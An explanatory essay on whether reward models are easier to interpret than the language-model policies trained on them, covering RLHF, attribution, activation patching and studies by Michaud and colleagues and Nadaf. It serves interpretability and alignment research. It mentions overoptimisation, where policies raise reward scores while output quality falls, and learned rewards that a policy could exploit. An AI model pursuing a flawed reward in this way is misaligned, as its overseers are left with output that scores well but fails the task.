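# Are reward models easier to interpret than the policies trained on them?

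## Reward models, policies and the tools for interpreting them

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text a single score for how good it is. Developers build reward models from people's judgements and use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

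Reward models and policies are both large networks with billions of parameters that nobody set by hand. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a network turns its input into its output. A safety researcher who wants to know what training has taught a chatbot could study either network, and researchers disagree about which is the better use of time.

### From human judgements to a trained policy

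The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers take a language model trained to continue text from the internet and teach it to answer questions. Next, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Last, they train the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, the three steps used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts and 31,000 prompts, respectively. The reward model and the policy both started from the question-answering model produced in the first step, which was their base network.

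The human data consist of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt with the better one marked. In an example from Lambert, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another calls the panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through. An annotator who picks the warmer reply records only that choice, not a rule about warmth or a score for either reply. Training has to find scores that fit many thousands of such choices.

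A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising, over all pairs,

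loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

with y₁ as the response that the annotator preferred. If the preferred response scores two points above the other, the loss is about 0.13. At equal scores it is 0.69, and with the order reversed it is 2.13.

The scores enter this formula only through their difference, and both belong to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss exactly where it was. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and the loss does not settle how a 3 for a poem compares with a 3 for a piece of code. (Reward functions can differ in other ways too and still rank all policies in the same order; theorists call them equivalent.)

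With the reward model finished, developers turn to the policy. It writes responses to new prompts, receives a score for each, and changes so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here π stands for the policy, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to possible responses. The first term is the average score of the responses it writes. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, which is usually the question-answering model from which the policy started. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average, over the policy's responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. A response that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes log 10, about 2.3, to the average. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the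 reference model but leaves less room to raise the score.

Developers add the penalty because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Past a certain point, the score can keep rising while the quality of the text falls, a failure called overoptimisation. Lambert's examples from failed training runs include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches badly wrong answers.

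The objective has an exact solution, which shows how the two terms trade off:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by one point. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Real training gets only part of the way to this ideal. The equation also runs backwards: from the probabilities of a policy and its reference model one can compute a reward function that would have produced that policy, and researchers call this the implicit reward.

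When ChatGPT came out, RLHF was the central part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as going through many rounds of training of several kinds. One kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. Some developers skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, and others have a language model write out a judgement. The classic RLHF reward model is therefore one of several influences on a finished chatbot, and some chatbots have no such model to inspect.

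### One network, two output layers

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. In an ordinary language model, that layer, called the unembedding, turns the network's final internal state into a score for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. Current vocabularies often hold 100,000 tokens or more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the reward models behind InstructGPT, in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the unembedding. This new layer, the reward head, multiplies the final internal state by a list of weights, written w_r, and adds up the results.

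*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analysed an open reward model of this kind, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 32 layers and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, so its reward head is a list of 4,096 weights. Llama 3.1, the language model it was built from, has about 128,000 such lists in its output layer, one for each token. The two models have the same design below the output layer.

A policy runs once for every token it writes, and each new token joins the text before the next run. A reward model runs once, on the prompt and the finished response, and outputs a score.

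### The tools

Some interpretability tools read a network's internal state without changing it, while others change the state and measure the effect on the output. Nearly all of them rely on a particular view of how computation works in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

In that picture, each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchLens* what this total can hold partway through the model. They took the vector at the word "Tower" after layer 20, in a prompt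 about the Eiffel Tower, and put it straight through the output layer, skipping any layers in between. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third.

The final state is a sum of what each component added, so if the output is a weighted total of that state, attribution can split the output into each component's contribution. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for a model choosing between two labels. Attention in layers 30 to 35 contributed +0.66 to the model's lead for one label over the other, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributed +0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. Attribution credits the last component to add something to the stream, though that component may only have passed on what an earlier one computed.

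Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause its behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activity of one component with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap for every component shows which ones carry this information. The choice of prompts determines what the swaps reveal. Using activity from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate the components that handle language. Inserting activity from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not shows which components are sufficient to restore the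 behaviour, and the reverse swap shows which are necessary to maintain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey by Naseem (2026), rates patching as the gold standard for causal claims and gives the amount of computation it needs as the drawback.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem that single numbers in the residual stream rarely mean anything. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have numbers by giving each concept its own direction (a particular mixture of the numbers) and letting the directions overlap. A direction that tracks a recognisable property of the text is called a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate the internal state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known case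 in which researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. When they amplified it, Claude talked only about the bridge and claimed to be it. A sparse autoencoder's approximation always loses some information, and people still have to work out what each feature stands for.

Researchers developed these tools mostly on models that generate text. *SAFER* (2025) points to the resulting gap for sparse autoencoders. Nadaf gives a reason that applies to the other tools too: they end by comparing the internal state with the vocabulary, which a reward model no longer has at its output. Nadaf compares the internal state with w_r instead.

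### What "more tractable" can mean

The claim that reward models are more tractable than policies may mean that they take less work to explain adequately. Nadaf reports that, for the Skywork model on a single A100 processor, attribution for one preference pair takes about 10 seconds, patching all 64 attention and MLP blocks takes about 30 minutes, and training a sparse autoencoder on one layer takes 8 to 24 hours. People then need additional time to interpret the results.

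It may also be a claim about faithfulness, meaning that the parts named in the explanation are the ones that produce the output. An explanation that is quick to compute may not be faithful. When Nadaf compared attribution with patching in two reward models, the size of a component's attributed contribution did not predict how much swapping its activity changed the score. The test used only one preference pair per category, so its exact figures deserve little weight, but it shows that a ten-second explanation and a thirty-minute one can identify different parts of the network.

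The claim may instead be about usefulness, meaning whether the explanation helps to answer a safety question, such as how the finished policy will behave. A faithful explanation can fail to do this. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a reward network for a small grid world in which an agent should move onto a goal block. They fed the network altered images and established that it had learned the wrong rule, giving a reward whenever no goal block was visible. Yet policies trained on the faulty reward did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true one, even in a version of the world with two goal blocks. The explanation of the reward network was correct, but anyone who used it to predict a failure in that world would have been wrong.

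*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes similar distinctions. It assesses separately whether features make sense to people, whether they reflect the network's mechanism, and whether they are of practical use for its behaviour.

### The argument and the main replies

The case for interpreting the reward model rests on three premises.

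1. Its function is simpler. What a system aims at takes less to describe than everything it does to get there. Michaud and colleagues expect the gap to widen as systems become more capable.
2. Its output is simpler. A reward model returns one number for any text, with little need for prompting and no long answer to sample, an advantage that Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a newsletter essay from early 2024, put forward as a new angle for auditing language models.
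3. It gives a direct view of the objective. The policy's training pushes towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so a researcher can look for faults there before anyone deploys a policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, recommend interpreting learned rewards for this purpose.

If all three hold, an hour studying the reward model should teach us more about what matters for safety than an hour studying the policy.

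One reply is that a policy may learn skills, habits or goals that its reward model does not contain, so inspecting the reward model would not reveal them. Michaud and colleagues, who put forward the first premise, still hold that interpreting policies is important because it can catch failures caused by imperfect optimisation. The other reply is that a reward model is as opaque as the language model it is built from, however short its output. A reward model built from a language model with eight billion parameters keeps nearly all of them beneath its reward head.

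## Whether an objective is simpler than the behaviour that pursues it

Michaud and colleagues support the first premise, that a system's aim is simpler than its behaviour, with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict the car's next turn but can predict that it will end up at the airport. Stating the goal takes four words, while describing the route takes many more and explaining how the driver chose it would take more still.

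Michaud and colleagues predict that the gap will widen because they expect what people want to stay about as complex as it is now, or to change slowly, while agents find ever more elaborate ways to achieve it. Explanations of policies would then get longer with each generation of systems, but explanations of reward functions would not. This prediction does not assume that human objectives are simple. In their view, nobody could write those objectives out by hand, which is why developers learn reward functions from data.

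Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what such predictions depend on. He can predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will beat a weaker grandmaster, even though he can't guess Kasparov's next move any better than the other player's. To predict the end of the drive, the passenger has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. These are all facts about the driver, who corresponds to the policy, and a reward model contains none of them. A researcher who knows what the reward model rewards can use this to predict how a chatbot will behave only if the chatbot pursues high scores and is good at getting them.

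### An old assumption

The idea that goals are shorter to describe than behaviour comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, quotes the field's founding paper, in which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their reason was practical, since a robot that has inferred a driver's goal can plan a new route on an unfamiliar road, where copying the driver's movements would fail. Nobody proved the claim in general, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a "presupposition" of the field.

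Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identifies degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that any observed policy fits many reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, because it makes them all optimal. To choose among the reward functions, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own, including a penalty on large rewards that pushes most rewards to zero. A reward function recovered this way is simple partly because the algorithm is designed to favour simple ones. That is a reason for caution about using its simplicity as evidence that objectives are simpler than behaviour.

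Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that simplicity alone is not enough to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They describe behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions, and they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Some of the simplest pairs that reproduce the behaviour are useless as accounts of what the person wants. For instance, the planner can just list the behaviour without using the reward, so any reward will do. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart of about the same length that produces the same behaviour with the opposite reward.

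### Checking a win and finding one

Chess is the best example of an objective that is simpler than the behaviour that pursues it. A player wins when the opponent's king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. That is the whole objective, and a short program can check whether it has been met. A network that plays at Kasparov's level has to contain much more than that program.

How much more complex a behaviour is than its objective depends on the measure of complexity. If complexity means the length of the shortest program, perfect chess is hardly more complex than the rules of chess, because a short program could try every continuation and keep the best move, although it would never finish in practice. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) makes the more general point that a description of the best actions can be shorter than a description of the environment and the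 rest of the problem. A trained network has to choose its move within a fixed amount of computation, so the more relevant measure is how large a network the task requires.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed this for several families of decision problems. In one, the agent receives a logical formula and sets its variables to true or false one at a time. The formula is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. The agent earns 1 if the final setting satisfies the whole formula, 0.5 if it gave up at the first step, and 0 otherwise. A small network of fixed depth can check a setting for formulas of any length. The best first move, however, depends on whether any satisfying setting exists. Deciding that is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for such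 problems. On assumptions that most computer scientists accept, no network with a fixed number of layers and a practical width can represent the optimal policy.

Feng and Zhong also built a family of problems without this gap. The agent works out the output of a logic circuit by choosing which gate to compute next, and it earns a reward when the final gate's value is 1. A good policy only has to pick gates whose inputs are ready, and a network of fixed depth can represent that policy as easily as the reward. So the premise holds only for some tasks, even when both the reward and the policy are exactly right.

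To see which case is more typical, Feng and Zhong used four standard robot simulations: a running cheetah, a humanoid, a four-legged "ant" and a pendulum that the agent must balance. They trained an agent on each, collected between 30,000 and 300,000 samples of its behaviour, and fitted networks of several sizes to the reward function and to the agent's policy. The networks fitted the reward with less error than the policy in every simulation and at every size. This is fair evidence for the premise in robotics, but programmers wrote those rewards as short formulas, and nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question.

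*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes a problem that shows how a network's size can differ from the difficulty of explaining it. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward of about 1 whenever the number is at least one half, meaning its first binary digit is 1. Each step shifts the digits one place to the left, and the agent can flip a digit far down the line at the same time. Each digit eventually reaches the front, so the best policy flips the distant digit whenever it is 0.

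Drawn as a graph, the reward is a step with two flat pieces. The optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, where H is roughly the number of future steps that matter, so a horizon of 20 steps gives about two million. Even a policy that earns 92 per cent of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. An ordinary network of fixed depth would have to be enormous to represent such a policy. Yet the rule "flip the digit at position H+1 if it is 0" fully describes the optimal policy. The theorems on network size therefore support the premise only indirectly, since a policy that needs a huge network may still have a short explanation.

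### When judging takes the skill of producing

People can recognise checkmate without being able to play chess well. Similarly, in an example from The Gradient, anyone can see whether a simulated robot is running properly, but almost nobody could write out the control signals that make it run.

Much of what people ask of a chatbot is hard to judge as well as to do. To judge a legal brief, a reader has to know which precedents apply, notice which argument is missing and anticipate the other side's reply. Those are most of the skills a lawyer needs to write one. To judge a proof, a reader has to check each step, and a gap that looks harmless may be the hardest part of the problem.

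Experiments with language models as judges show that the difficulty of judging depends heavily on what they have to check. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) compared automatic judgements with human labels on 80 solutions. A judge that checked only the final answer matched the labels almost perfectly, even though it ran on a small model. A single general-purpose model that judged the whole solution, including the reasoning, matched them poorly. The researchers then used four specialised judges, each checking the reasoning for one kind of fault, and agreement rose to an F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines missed faults and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) The remaining disagreements involved subtle reasoning that expert mathematicians handle well. Both criteria are easy to state, but checking whether a proof is sound takes far more mathematics than checking whether its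 answer is right.

A judge does much better with a correct solution to compare against. In *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), a language model assessed written plans for solving competitive programming problems, using an expert's solution to each problem as a reference. It agreed strongly with a human expert on whether a plan was correct, but less well on how serious the mistakes were. Part of its skill came from the expert's solution, which a reward model usually doesn't have because it receives only the prompt and the response.

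In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) had language models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, compared an automatic judge's marks with those of a real examining committee, and concluded that the automatic judge did badly. These judges were language models that wrote out assessments, and newer models will have changed the levels of agreement. But there is no reason to expect that a network that outputs a single number could judge a brief without the same legal knowledge.

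This weakens the argument that the gap will widen. Suppose a policy learns to write proofs that its predecessors could not. What people want, a correct proof, takes no longer to describe than before. But the reward model has to follow harder mathematics to recognise one, so it may have to grow along with the policy. Michaud and colleagues' reasoning about growth therefore applies to what people want, but it applies to the reward model only for tasks like chess, where checking stays easy however good the player becomes.

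A policy can also be simpler than the reward model that trained it. If a policy answers every prompt with the same refusal, one sentence describes it completely. The reward model still has to score every possible response to every prompt, including those the policy will never write. Reading a few of the policy's answers is enough to learn what it does. The reward model is more useful for finding out why the policy ended up that way, since it may score refusals too highly.

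### The rule people meant and the rule the network learned

An objective may be simple while the network that approximates it is not. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng wanted to teach a system to drive, a task in which it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off one desirable thing against another. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, such as speed. Given these features, the reward function is just a short list of weights. No such list of features exists for text, so a reward model has to compute whatever features it uses from raw words, using the large language model beneath its reward head.

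The network may also learn a rule that is simpler than the true objective but wrong. Michaud and colleagues tested this possibility in worlds where the true reward can be written in one line of code. They trained reward networks on the reward's exact values in situations that an expert policy had encountered, so the data contained no human error or bias. If the networks still learned the wrong rule, networks trained on real human judgements should do no better.

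The grid world is an 11-by-11 greyscale image. The goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the true reward is 1 when the agent moves onto it and 0 otherwise. The reward network receives one image from before the move and one from after. To compute the true reward, it has to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second.

The researchers began with a saliency map, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Nearly all the sensitivity was in the second image, so the network could not be using the true rule, which needs the first image to locate the goal. They guessed that it had learned the shortcut already described, a reward of 1 whenever no goal block is visible. The shortcut never failed in training because an agent that reaches the goal covers it.

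They then built images by hand to test the guess:

- With the goal block removed altogether, the network gave almost 1. The correct reward was 0.
- With two goal blocks and the agent on one of them, it gave almost 0. The correct reward was 1.
- With many goal blocks and the agent on one of them, it gave a large negative number. The correct reward was again 1.

The last result refines the guess. Visible goal blocks push the output down, and extra blocks push it below zero.

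In TwoGoals, the version with a block in both corners, the network's output was wrong nearly everywhere. It gave about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Reaching a block still scored higher, which explains why the faulty reward did so little harm to the policies trained on it. Michaud and colleagues say the shortcut would be disastrous in a world with an object that deletes all the goal blocks. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would get no true reward.

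### Two Atari games

The second set of experiments used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out blocks, and Seaquest, a submarine game. The true reward is 1 when the player scores a point and 0 otherwise. The reward network receives the last four frames as small greyscale images. Since single pixels mean little in these games, the researchers blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed.

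Blurring the ball had the most consistent effect in Breakout, as one would hope, but in Seaquest blurring the score display did. Breakout also shows a score, but updates it one step after the point, too late to be useful. Seaquest updates it immediately, so the network could detect a point from a change in the score's pixels, without reading the digits.

Removing the score from the screen confirmed this. The Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, and the Seaquest network's became much noisier. Michaud and colleagues then trained policies for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the learned one, with and without the score displayed. The reward networks had been trained only with the score on screen.

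| Game | Score display | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the score removed, the learned Seaquest reward produced a policy with 58 per cent of the return that the true reward achieved, and the Breakout reward produced one with 35 per cent, even though the blurring results had made the Breakout reward look sound and the Seaquest one look noisy. This difference between the games may be chance, because each condition has a single figure with no indication of how much it varies between runs. However, the learned reward did much worse than the true one in all four conditions, and the blurring results for Breakout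 did not suggest why.

### Tractable, with the wrong tools

Michaud and colleagues think that checking learned rewards is tractable, for the same reasons that they predict a widening gap. But they found their tools poorly suited to the job, because such tools measure only the size of a change in the output, regardless of whether it affects the policy. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number changes every output but leaves the best policy the same, so a tool of this kind will flag a harmless change. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes the numbers very little, so the tool may miss it, even though the swap can change what the policy does.

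They call their methods conservative because they pick up many irrelevant differences along with the major ones. They also warn that the methods may miss real faults and give engineers a false sense of security. They wanted a tool that counts only the differences that matter to a policy. A measure called EPIC already compares reward functions in roughly this way, but it needs the correct reward function for comparison, which nobody has outside the laboratory.

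The grid-world result supports the optimistic conclusion. One saliency map and three hand-made tests were enough to recover an unexpected rule that can be stated in one sentence. Michaud and colleagues also argue more broadly that rewards are easier to understand than policies, but they did not try to interpret the policies they trained, so they don't know how long that would have taken or how much it would have revealed.

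In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) knew of only one other attempt to interpret deep learned reward functions, by Michaud and colleagues. Their method takes a stretch of a policy's behaviour, generates an alternative that starts from the same situation, and shows the average reward of each. If driving straight gets an average reward of 4 and swerving gets 2, the user can infer that the reward function penalises swerving. An agent could actually take either course of action, which rules out impossible scenes like a goal world without a goal.

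Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated burning building with seven people to rescue. They gave the explanations to a second neural network, as a stand-in for human readers, and measured how well it predicted the rewards of behaviour it had not encountered. The explanations made its predictions more accurate, though not perfect.

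## What a single-number output makes easier to analyse

Michaud et al. and Wehner et al. learned about their reward networks by changing the input and comparing the outputs. With a reward model for text, a researcher can also see how the network forms the score, because the last step of the calculation is a plain sum. This sum is the main technical support for the second premise, that reward models are easier to interpret because they return one number.

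### From the final state to the score

As a formula, the reward head's calculation is

r = w_r · h_final + b.

Here h_final is the network's final internal state at the last token of the response, w_r is the reward head's list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means "multiply matching entries and add the results". If the state had only two entries, 3 and 1, and the weights were 1 and −2, the score would be (3 × 1) + (1 × −2) + b = 1 + b.

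The final state is the running total in the residual stream. With e for the last token's starting vector, and a and m for what each layer's attention and MLP add, the total for a model with 32 layers, numbered from 0, is

h_final = e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₃₁ + m₃₁.

Multiplying a sum by w_r gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding afterwards, so

r = w_r·e + w_r·a₀ + w_r·m₀ + … + w_r·a₃₁ + w_r·m₃₁ + b.

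The score is now a sum of 65 contributions plus b. Each contribution is a positive or negative number in the same units as the score. The difference between the two scores in a preference pair is also a sum of 65 terms, each equal to the preferred response's contribution minus the rejected response's, because b cancels.

Real models also apply a norm before the reward head, which divides the final state by σ, a measure of its overall size (the square root of the average of its squared entries). *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy's output is an exact sum of this kind as long as σ keeps its value from that run. The same algebra applies to a reward head, so dividing every contribution by that σ makes the sum exact. Nadaf leaves the division out of the attribution formula, accepting a small inconsistency to keep the equations simpler.

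Even with the division, the sum accounts only for the score the model gave. It doesn't show how the score would change if a component were removed, because every component affects σ and removing one rescales all the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the resulting error in a GPT-2 language model by removing each attention head's output from the final state and recomputing the norm. Averaged over all the heads, the attributed contribution differed from the true effect by about half the size of that effect.

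### Three claimed advantages

Nadaf built the reward-lens library around this sum and gives three reasons why reward models may be easier to study than models that generate text.

A reward model gives a whole answer one score, so there is only one number to explain. In a policy built on Llama 3.1, each of the 65 components contributes to the scores of about 128,000 tokens, so a full attribution is a table with 65 rows and 128,000 columns, and a 200-token answer has 200 such tables. For a reward model built on the same model, the full attribution is one column of 65 numbers for the whole answer.

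Preference pairs also supply ready-made contrasts for activation patching, whereas a researcher studying a policy has to invent them, like the prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum. But preference pairs are much less controlled. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations for exploratory work, and the Louvre and Colosseum prompts differ only in the landmark. Two replies to a user panicking about a presentation differ in tone, length, advice and nearly every word, so when swapping activations between them changes the score, the researcher can't tell which difference was responsible.

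The third advantage is that a reward model comes with a fixed direction to measure along, w_r, whereas in a policy the researcher has to choose which tokens to compare. Researchers can compare w_r with anything they can express as a direction in the final state.

Nadaf did this for six concepts, including agreement, confidence and hedging. Each concept's direction was the average difference between the internal states for contrasting texts, such as confident and unconfident ones. In the Skywork model, the agreement direction had a cosine of 0.34 with w_r (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding one unit of it to the internal state raised the score by 1.0, and adding more raised the score linearly. Nadaf calls this linearity a strong signal that the model represents agreement as a direction.

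The nearly straight line is weak evidence because the library by default adds the direction at the final layer, where only the norm and the reward head remain, so almost any direction would produce one. Dividing the rise in score by the cosine gives between 2.8 and 2.95 for all six concepts, as expected if the experiment mostly measured the length of w_r. The directions also may not capture the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both directions raised the score, with cosines of 0.26 and 0.25. The two directions probably share something else, such as better writing in the positive examples.

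### When a small contribution has a large effect

A component's contribution to the score can differ greatly from the effect of removing that component. Suppose b is zero and a reward model has three components that contribute 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3, for a score of 3.0. The second component detects whether the response addresses the question, and the third uses that signal to evaluate the quality of the answer. If a researcher removes the second component, its 0.5 is lost. The third component also stops receiving the signal, so its contribution drops from 2.3 to 0.2. The score falls by 2.6 to 0.4, although the second component contributed only 0.5.

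McGrath and colleagues use terms from causal inference to distinguish these quantities. The direct effect, 0.5 in the example, is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original activity. The total effect, 2.6, also counts how later components respond. The remaining 2.1 is the indirect effect, which reaches the output through the third component. Attribution measures only the direct effect. Measuring the total effect requires changing the component and running the rest of the network again.

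Removing a component can also change the output less than its attribution suggests. McGrath and colleagues removed layers one at a time from a seven-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally reduce the leading answer's score reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together offset about 70 per cent of the removed layer's direct effect, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would have a total effect of about 0.3.

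A head's direct effect can even have the opposite sign to its overall effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that later attention can cancel what an earlier head added, so a head that appears to support an answer may lower that answer's score overall. The norm alone can have a similar effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes a head in the last attention layer of a small model, Pythia-160M, with only the norm after it. Removing this head sometimes increased the model's lead for the right answer, even when the head's direct effect supported that answer.

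### Results from two reward models

Nadaf tested the library on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and on ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which gives separate scores for 19 qualities and combines them using weights that depend on the prompt. Each model scored about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models.

One experiment measured the depth at which the preference forms. The library's Reward Lens multiplies the state after each layer by w_r, as if the reward head came directly after that layer. Nadaf recorded the depth at which the gap between the two responses' scores first reached half its final size, on a scale from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Another experiment ranked the 64 attention and MLP blocks by attributed contribution and by patching effect, then compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means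 the reverse order.

| Category | Pairs | Depth, Skywork | Depth, ArmoRM | Rank correlation, Skywork (one pair) | Rank correlation, ArmoRM (one pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 | 0.73 | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 | 0.78 | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 | 0.68 | not given | not given |

Preference formed late in Skywork for every category, but earlier on average in ArmoRM, where the timing varied far more from pair to pair. Nadaf suggests that a single mechanism in Skywork assembles the preference near the output. But the preference may form earlier than the lens shows, because the lens detects it only once the network has written it along w_r. An earlier layer could represent the same preference in another direction, and later layers could then convert it into the form that the reward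 head uses.

Attribution also ranked the last layer's MLP among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category where Nadaf counted, in both models. Skywork's lists of top contributors were nearly the same across categories, while ArmoRM's overlapped by only about half.

Patching ranked the model's components differently from attribution. Nadaf took one pair of responses from each of three categories, ran the model on the preferred response and swapped in activity from the rejected one, block by block. The rank correlation between the two methods averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, attribution ranked the last three MLPs highest, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Patching ranked the first layer's MLP highest with 30.31 points, followed by the second layer's MLP with 11.53 and the first layer's attention with 6.09. Patching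 the late MLPs had almost no effect. On the correctness pair, the largest effects, of 13 to 16 points, came from patching attention in the middle of the network.

### How much weight the mismatch can bear

This is a single-author preprint, and the comparison is based on six runs. The way the library swaps activity gives further reasons to doubt the comparison.

The first layer's MLP processes the words of the text before the network has combined them much, so swapping its activity is close to swapping the input. Replacing one response with the other would lower the score by the difference between their scores, which averaged 6.4 points on the helpfulness pairs. The swap moved the score by 30.31 points, nearly five times that average. This suggests that the swap produced an abnormal state, in which the first MLP's output belonged to one text and everything around it to another. The 30.31 points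 may therefore reflect how badly the network handles such a mixture more than how much it relies on that MLP for ordinary text. Nadaf's library includes a tool that flags states far from those seen on normal text, but the comparison used the ordinary patching tool.

The near-zero effect of the last MLP is also odd. Only the norm and the reward head come after this MLP, so a complete swap there should change the score by roughly the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses. If the 5.60 points are that difference, the patching effect should have been of similar size. Nadaf attributes the near-zero effect to redundancy, since parallel paths can compensate for a missing late MLP, but no later component can compensate for a swap at the last one.

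The library's treatment of length may be the cause. Two responses rarely have the same number of tokens, so the library swaps activity only up to the length of the shorter one. When the rejected response is shorter, the preferred response's last token keeps its own activity. The reward head uses only the state at that token, which the last MLP's output at other tokens cannot affect. The measured effect of the last MLP is then exactly zero, however much that MLP contributes to the reward.

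Rank correlations over many components can also be misleading. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its attribution method with patching across 1,024 attention heads and found a correlation of only 0.39. About 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so noise largely determined their order. Such noise cannot fully explain Nadaf's result, because the two methods there also disagreed about the largest components.

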